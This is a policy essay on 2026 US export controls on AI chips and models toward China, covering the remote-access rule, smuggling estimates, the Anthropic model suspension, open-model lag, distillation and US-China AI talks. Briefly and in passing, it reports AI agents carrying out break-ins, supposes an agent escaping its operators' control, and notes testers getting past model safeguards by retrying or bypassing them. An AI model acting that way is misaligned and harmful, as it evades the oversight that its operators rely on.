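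Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A company in Beijing could therefore use a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and receive only the results of its calculations.

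The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A supplier that knows its chips will go to such a data centre needs a licence, and officials review applications case by case. The rule does not declare the renting itself to be an export.

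A "significant" amount is more than 12 million TPP, which equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H200s would need about four months to train DeepSeek's V3 model and more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule is therefore strict enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a frontier model at any one foreign site, but it still allows smaller models and research.

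Chinese companies could try to rent just under the limit from many providers. Forty data centres with 700 H200s each would supply 28,000 chips. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system. If the 40 sites ran one training job together, they might well count as linked, but somebody would have to notice the connection, and the rule doesn't create a common office where operators would report small rentals.

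The foreign data centres must also check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after receiving its chips, the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works on a company that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but is weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs.

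The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what it calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need this licence as long as the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports must be monthly. The exemption covers only the licence requirement based on destination. An American cloud company in Johor can receive its chips without a licence, but its supplier would still need one if it knew that the site would rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

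Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media, are exempt from the limit on serving Chinese companies. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does both, and officials will have trouble telling the two uses apart unless they also require customers to keep records of what they run.

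A Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States appears to fall outside the rule, because nobody exports the chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to cover foreign access to American technology more directly.

The rule closes the rental gap and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show TSMC that their products are not AI chips. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials issued almost two years earlier.

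The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will have to enforce the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, takes this as a sign that Commerce resisted until the White House forced it to publish. If he is right, the number of licences Commerce grants before 17 February will be the first test of the rule.

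### When a model is the export

A model can cross a border in several ways. A developer might send the weights abroad, or let a foreign employee study them in California, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign customer might also use the model over the internet while the weights stay on an American server, which, unlike the first two, does not resemble a traditional export.

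The Diffusion Rule added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of controlled technology. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Like any fixed compute threshold, it would have become less effective as training methods improved.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, as it had with Nvidia. He calls this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

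The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain what amounted to a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Such letters are not public, according to Just Security, so outsiders could not check either account against the government's evidence.

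The order's legal basis was weakest for ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but the order stopped people from asking any question. A Harvard Law Review blog essay objects that a model's answers do not exist until it writes them, and that potential access to them is not a release under the bureau's own interpretation. The House evidently also thought existing law was insufficient, since it had passed a bill on remote access five months earlier.

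The government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access to both models returned on 1 July. A wider arrangement has since developed, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for models. As of October, the administration had not published its framework or said which models the framework covers.

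The order shows how quickly a government can make a closed model unavailable, which could be useful in an emergency. But export law was a poor tool for doing this. The order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign. If developers start checking nationality, the next such order could leave a dangerous model running for millions of American users. It could also lock out the foreign researchers at the company who know how to repair the model, as Rozenshtein warns.

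### Why nobody can recall published weights

Export limits on a model stop working once its developer has published the weights. Export law generally doesn't cover published information, and the Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain them after release, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains. DeepSeek's V3, for example, takes up about 700 gigabytes, so anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about an hour and a half, and every copy would work as well as the original.

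In 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people who had already downloaded the files kept them. A government trying to recall a model's weights would have the same trouble, and it would also have to search computers in countries where its orders have no force.

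Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the danger if officials apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is before a model is published. The US government cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing, but it can limit the chips the developer trains on, which may delay the model. Limiting the chips needed to run the model afterwards is much less promising, because so few are needed. A single server with eight H200s can hold all of DeepSeek's V3 in memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is about 127,000, around 1% of what a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

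## What export limits have achieved, and whether they make accidents less likely

American export limits could hold back Chinese AI without making accidents less likely, so the two claims need separate evidence. Counting chips helps show whether the limits hold China back. The effect on accidents depends on how developers and governments behave when one country is ahead, and there is far less data on that.

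### Computing power in China

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to customs records used in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Other data on China also have gaps, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds. But even if China's share were 15%, the United States would have almost five times as much.

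Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them this year, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Their combined computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's Horinger site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

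The controls clearly cause part of this. Without ASML's best machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors on a square millimetre as TSMC does. High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and about 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

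The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result using assumptions that favour Huawei. Even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, they would have only about 2% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Both estimates leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, but they also leave out Google, which designs many AI chips.

Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. When Washington allowed sales again that July, China restricted the imports itself. In November 2026, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's wish to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimates that the January rule could allow up to a million chips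 of that class into China, but licensed sales have been far lower.

IFP has modelled the effect of selling China better chips. With no American chip exports to China and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China that year. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. Some chips have always been smuggled into China, so a ban would have a smaller effect than IFP modelled.

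### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody keeps records of all smuggled chips, so researchers work from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that, according to indictments and news reports, had left legitimate supply chains, about 280,000 H100s' worth. It adjusted this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For example,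 70 sellers with 2,000 chips each would sell 140,000 a year, which is what CNAS estimated for 2024. Epoch AI's calculation gave about 700,000 for the two years.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If journalists and the authorities find 80% of it, the total is only slightly larger than the known cases, but if they find 10%, smugglers may have supplied most of China's AI chips.

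Other evidence suggests that the smuggling trade is large. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price of the servers in the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy computing power equivalent to roughly 180,000 H100 chips. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the sellers may well have exaggerated.

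Export controls still have an effect despite smuggling, because smugglers charge more for chips, which can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, less than a hundredth of the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. Chinese developers evidently think the chips are worth the higher price. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

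### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips when it catalogued the company's sites. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

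American prosecutors first officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling on 8 December 2026. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that they charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with diverting Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. No court has ruled on the charges, Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* adds that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, or about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server.

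The December charges also raise the possibility that Epoch AI's estimate is too high. In April it counted the Super Micro case and Megaspeed's missing chips separately because they appeared to involve different companies, but some servers may be in both counts. Together, the two make up almost nine-tenths of the known cases.

The US government was slow to act on its suspicions. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that four government agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not wanted this. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators that diverted chips probably leaked from a "customer's customer's customer". Location checks could catch such a leak even if Nvidia did not know who that customer was.

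### Renting and copying

Chinese developers can also rent computing power from foreign clouds instead of owning chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the amount China rents this year at the equivalent of a million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is more than Huawei's whole output. The forecast dates from October, before the new American rule on foreign data centres, so the 2027 figure should be much lower if the rule works.

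Chip limits have little direct effect on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions over the internet, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Collecting 100 billion tokens at $20 per million would cost $2 million, against about $140 million for a training run of 10^26 operations on rented H100s. The developer still has to train a capable model first, and a model that only imitates another is unlikely to overtake it. But distillation lets the developer skip much of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

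On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. In November, Reuters reported that one unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Asia Times, a news site based in Hong Kong, reports that companies such as DeepSeek turned to distillation as Washington tightened its chip controls. If so, the controls pushed developers towards distillation.

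### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most public measures compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. This works fairly well as a comparison between China and the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on a general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares scores on an index of cybersecurity tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own simulated cyberattacks to match open models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*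 collects several more comparisons, and *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Test | Date of the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI's new cyber ranges | December 2026 | about 5 months |
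| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | undated | 8 to 10 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since, because nobody has published a better open model, and it will shrink when somebody does.

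The choice of test matters more. Developers can train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, because the questions are on the internet. This probably explains why the gap is nearly twice as long on private ones, which they cannot train for. Old benchmarks also become so easy that they no longer distinguish new models, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* rescales the scores for each period. Even two indices from the same company can disagree. The index Raschka cites, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Willison's (2026) *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, written at the model's launch, reports that on another of the firm's indices Kimi scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, while Fable scored 53.

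None of these measures of the American lead covers unreleased models, so the true lead is probably longer. It may also grow soon. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### What the gap would be without the controls

A gap of three or seven months does not show what effect the controls have had, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be if it had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. Many things besides chips affect who is ahead. Amazon can buy those chips, yet Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December, was 177 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's method, almost twice as far as Kimi.

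By a rough calculation, China's shortage of computing power alone would put its models about 13 months behind American ones. The United States has acquired about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. If developers need about one-sixth as much computing each year for the same result, better methods would take that long to make up for the shortage. Nearly every public measure puts Chinese models closer than 13 months. Distillation, published research and rented chips may each partly explain why the gap is smaller. Kaplan's figures may also help explain it. If most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, a Chinese developer can gather enough chips for one such run even though China has far fewer in total.

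Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is also surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, *My bets on open models mid 2026*, he thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. In the original Interconnects article, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he treats the long-term contest as a question of economics more than ability.

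The shortage of chips may hurt Chinese companies more after training, when they need computing power to serve customers and run agents. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices probably explain part of the gap. The controls have probably limited the amount of AI China can run considerably more than the quality of its best model.

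### Why holding China back might prevent accidents

Having fewer companies at the frontier should make a serious accident less likely. If each frontier developer had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, ten of them would have an 18% chance of at least one, and six would have an 11% chance. But export controls have probably not reduced the number of frontier developers, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released strong models this year. The best-known break-ins by AI agents so far involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which American export limits do not restrain.

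Supporters can answer that a delay is useful even if nobody drops out, because Chinese developers often publish their weights and their safeguards are weak. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this just by trying again.

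Until such models catch up, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. They need the time, as Epoch AI researchers showed when they used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Giving defenders this time is probably the best safety argument for the controls. Its value depends on how many weeks of the delay the controls cause, which nobody knows.

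A lead over China might also give American developers room to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a safety slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. Lim and Kok report that he also warned that China taking the lead in AI would be very dangerous for everyone, including America. Anyone who holds both views needs China to stay behind during the slowdown, and export limits are the obvious way to achieve that. Anthropic would also profit from weaker competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

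Export limits don't hold back an American developer's closest rivals, which are usually American too. On the index Willison cites, Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 in October. If Anthropic had stopped for three months, it would have lost ground to OpenAI and Google however few chips China had. The US government could solve this by making all American developers pause together, but the Trump administration has shown no wish to. It cannot make Chinese developers pause, and if they kept up their pace, a three-month American pause would use up nearly all of Raschka's 93 days. They might slow down, since any that rely on distillation would have no new American models to learn from.

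Bessent says Beijing wants to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead, The Daily Signal reported in May. But that lead gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to bargain, and Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, predicted that the United States would not compromise on export controls or access to technology, the issues China cares about most. If China can't win relief by cooperating, existing controls give it no reason to cooperate. American officials could reply that the threat of new controls is enough, as it was when China began allowing inspections in 2022.

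Chinese state media and commentators say the opposite, that Washington asked for the talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand. Each side's explanation flatters that side, and neither side has much evidence beyond the fact that the talks took place.

### Why it might cause them

A developer that is behind has more reason to skip safety tests, and its government has less reason to insist on them if it feels held back. Chinese writers describe export controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times wrote in July that Washington no longer expects to knock China out in one blow and is trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

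Chinese companies would still race each other and American companies without the export controls. Some influential people in China care less about having the best model. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of the central bank, said in June that China's advantage lies in its many factories and uses for AI. Developers who agree with him lose little by being a few months behind.

The pressure to race also depends on the size of the gap. A company that is three months behind can catch up by skipping three months of tests, but a company that is two years behind gains almost nothing by doing so. Partly effective controls that keep China only slightly behind may therefore create more pressure to race than fully effective ones would.

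Export limits also make computing power harder to locate. If smugglers' customers had been able to buy their chips legally, Nvidia's sales records would have shown roughly where to look for them. Instead, perhaps 660,000 H100s' worth of chips are in places few outsiders know about, enough for about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Chinese-made chips are also hard to trace, and Epoch AI thinks the controls are pushing more work onto them, which helps Huawei find faults in its software.

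Huawei would probably have grown without the export controls, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and turned down American chips when it could have had them. Huawei's output is still small. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but failed, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Supporters of the controls have more trouble answering the part of this objection about smuggled chips, because buyers would have no reason to smuggle chips they could buy legally.

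Asia Times reports a consensus in China that further curbs will only push companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese companies have also become good at getting more out of limited computing power, for example by using only the relevant part of a model for each question. Cheap models are available to more people, including careless and malicious ones. Running a long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far in the attack.

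But American companies also want models that are cheap to run, and Google researchers were building models that use only part of their network at a time years before the first chip controls. The shortage may have given companies another reason to publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still win them over by letting them run the model on their own machines. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, though, because Meta and Amazon have published weights without facing one.

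Lost goodwill is the hardest of these drawbacks to measure. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, and Chen Xia expected the September talks to produce only "toothless" clauses. Yet Xi agreed to an incident channel after four years of chip controls, and he met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the latest ones. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism does not need strategic trust, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. If he is right, the controls do little harm to a warning channel but would damage any measure that requires the two sides to be open with each other.

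### What CoCom achieved in four decades

The United States has tried before to deny rivals technology over the long term. From 1949, it and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty. Officials from the member governments, eventually 17 of them, met in Paris and kept lists of restricted weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology. A member generally needed the others' consent to sell a listed item to a communist country. The committee closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

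Soviet computing fell steadily further behind in those years, and many Western estimates from the 1980s put the gap at roughly a decade or more. CoCom surely contributed, but Soviet leaders also decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers instead of developing their own designs, and central planning gave factories little reason to improve anything. Historians cannot say how large the gap would have been without CoCom, and Epoch AI likewise cannot say how capable Kimi would be without the chip rules.

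Companies in CoCom member countries also evaded its controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The other member governments found out only several years later. Some analysts doubt that the machines made much difference, since Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter.

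CoCom's export limits did not keep the Soviet Union from having the most dangerous technology of the time. It had about 40,000 nuclear warheads at its peak in the 1980s, because a government with few good computers can give the military priority in using them. China could do the same with AI chips. A state could fairly easily reserve two-fifths of Horinger's capacity for one large training run, though this would be a major commitment for a company. CoCom's experience suggests that export limits can keep a rival's whole industry behind for decades but do much less to stop a project its leaders really want.

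Lagging in technology did not make the Soviet Union a safer rival. The false missile alarm of September 1983 came from a satellite warning system that Moscow had rushed into service. Nobody has shown that Western computers would have prevented it, and the US government would not have offered them for that purpose. Still, a country that lacks good technology may also lack good safety equipment, and its accidents can hurt the countries that restricted its access. An American official deciding which exports to China to restrict today would have good reason to exempt anything used mainly to monitor AI agents or shut them down.

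## How the measures help and hinder each other, and how they compare with stronger ones

A record of who holds which chips can help officials catch smugglers and help one government check another's account of its AI projects. But a government that thinks the record exists mainly to deny it chips won't help maintain it. Many of the small measures are linked like this, so a decision about one changes what the others can do.

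### Where one measure strengthens another

Export limits depend heavily on chip records. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found about 50,000 fewer chips than the company had reportedly imported. With a register of serial numbers and regular location checks, officials could have started looking when the first few hundred chips stopped responding.

The same records could later test a government's declarations. Suppose a company has 20,000 registered H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they can perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the company declares a run of 10^26 operations over that period, it would need chips that are missing from the register to finish at that rate. If it declares only 2 × 10^25, about two-thirds of its capacity is unexplained. Ordinary customer work may account for the rest, but officials would know how much capacity to ask about.

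A working incident channel would let American and Chinese officials ask each other about events they can't explain. Suppose American thermal images show that Huawei's site at Horinger has gone cold overnight. The power may have failed, or the operators may have shut everything down because an AI agent escaped their control, or they may be moving the chips elsewhere. If China's duty officer replies that a transformer burned out and power will return on Thursday, analysts can check on Thursday whether the fans are running. Chinese officials might meanwhile suspect an American cyberattack. The American duty officer could not rule that out immediately, but could ask American developers whether any of them had lost control of an agent.

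Incident notices would also make shared testing more useful. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in an October post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that without notices there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risk develops. Twenty real notices would probably tell testers more about what to look for than another exchange of general principles.

### Talks without chips

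Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, and several American policy writers had recommended something similar. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favor a modest exchange of technical practice while excluding export controls from the negotiations. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety". Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, opposes any agreement that weakens the controls and doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would restrain China.

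A trade of chips for promises would be lopsided. If the United States sent 200,000 H200s in return for a Chinese promise to test models before release, and China stopped testing a year later, China would still have the chips. The United States could license the chips in yearly batches, but Chinese buyers may not want to depend on a supplier that can cut them off. Harding cites a July report that China's purchase of Boeing aircraft was at risk for this reason.

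If chip controls hinder safety talks, the talks should go better when Washington eases the controls and worse when it tightens them. The record fits this only loosely. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted, and the talks produced no result. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States eased some controls around the Beijing summit of May 2026, including those on the H200 chip. The leaders revived the AI talks around the same time. But chip controls were absent from the summit itself, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes their absence partly to China's push to make its own chips. In September the two governments agreed on the incident channel without any concession on chips.

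November was a harder test. The day after Washington published its rule on rented computing power, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Yet Xi then went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting of about an hour.

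It is less clear whether the AI dialogue's November round took place, because neither government appears to have announced that it did. Yuyuan Tantian cited someone involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been short in September, so the November round would take up specifics. Officials needed to settle most of the details that the channel lacks: which incidents each side must report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if a side fails to report. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the round as set for November. Also on 24 November, Caixin reported that the United States had put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist.

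If the dialogue was delayed, the chip rule may be the reason, but the cause could also be bureaucratic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that combines technical expertise, authority over national security and access to top leaders. A few weeks' delay would therefore be weak evidence of a boycott. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and the chip rule's grace period for foreign data centres ends on 17 February. If both dates pass and neither side has named a duty desk, it will be harder to argue that the chip controls did no diplomatic harm.

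Beijing has also tied the dialogue to its wider relationship with Washington. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman calls the dialogue integral to a relationship of "strategic stability". This link protects the dialogue while relations are good, but makes it an obvious thing for Beijing to cancel when they are bad, as it did with military talks in 2022. The incident desks should therefore be separate from the dialogue, so that their phone line stays open if a meeting is cancelled.

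### When an honest answer is a confession

Bessent said in September that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, Stanciuc reports. But American chip tracking provides transparency in only one direction, because chips in the United States are exempt.

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published two conditions that many observers took as official: that both sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States first prove any rules would be equally effective against its own companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that Washington has already largely met the second, because it has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open-weight models. That is a fair answer for models, but not for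 chips.

Export limits also make it risky for a country to declare its training runs honestly. If China declared a run that used smuggled chips, American prosecutors would want to investigate. Beijing would therefore omit such runs, and Washington would then have evidence that China's declaration was false.

American census law deals with a similar conflict by forbidding other agencies to use a person's answers against them, because otherwise many people would lie or refuse to answer. Washington could likewise promise not to use Chinese declarations to enforce its export laws. Congress would probably oppose this because it would mean ignoring evidence of smuggling. A more realistic arrangement is to keep the two systems apart, with the Commerce Department tracking exported chips and the two governments exchanging only national totals. Those totals would be harder to check, but Beijing could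 provide them without identifying smugglers.

### Did the hotline lead to arms limits?

Discussing farm trade, George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that both sides may want to start with something relatively easy, which "can also build more mutual trust". Advocates of small AI measures often make the same argument, and Cold War history seems to support it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and accepted the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972.

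The order of the two agreements fits this theory, but their dates fit it less well. Diplomats signed the test ban on 5 August 1963, and the hotline did not open until 30 August, so neither side could have learned to trust the other by using it before signing the test ban. More likely, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders into both agreements. Negotiators had also been working on a test ban since 1958. They had got stuck on inspections, which were an issue because underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes. Moscow would allow only two or three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in under two weeks.

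The missile limits came much later, and the hotline's best-known success did not speed them up. Less than two weeks after the messages of June 1967, Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused. A year later the two governments agreed to hold talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. It had about 100 long-range land-based missiles in 1963 and more than 1,500 by 1972, when the United States had 1,054. Each side could also count the other's launchers by satellite.

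The negotiators working on missile limits also produced two smaller agreements in 1971, one on nuclear accidents and one on a satellite hotline. The navies' agreement on incidents at sea was signed the day before the missile limits. Elsewhere, hotlines have not led to limits on the number of nuclear weapons, though the American and Chinese leaders have had one since 1998 and the Indian and Pakistani armies since 1971.

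A small measure is more likely to lead to a limit if it produces something that the limit requires. Satellite photographs did this for the 1972 missile limits, because Washington and Moscow could each use them to see whether the other was cheating. For AI, chip registers and a record of incidents could do the same, but a hotline could not. The Soviet example is also awkward for supporters of export limits, because Moscow accepted a ceiling once it had roughly as many missiles as Washington, and the chip controls are meant to keep China from reaching parity. China may still accept limits while it is behind if it fears American accidents more than it resents the gap, but the Cold War gives little reason to expect this.

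### Could small steps make real limits less likely?

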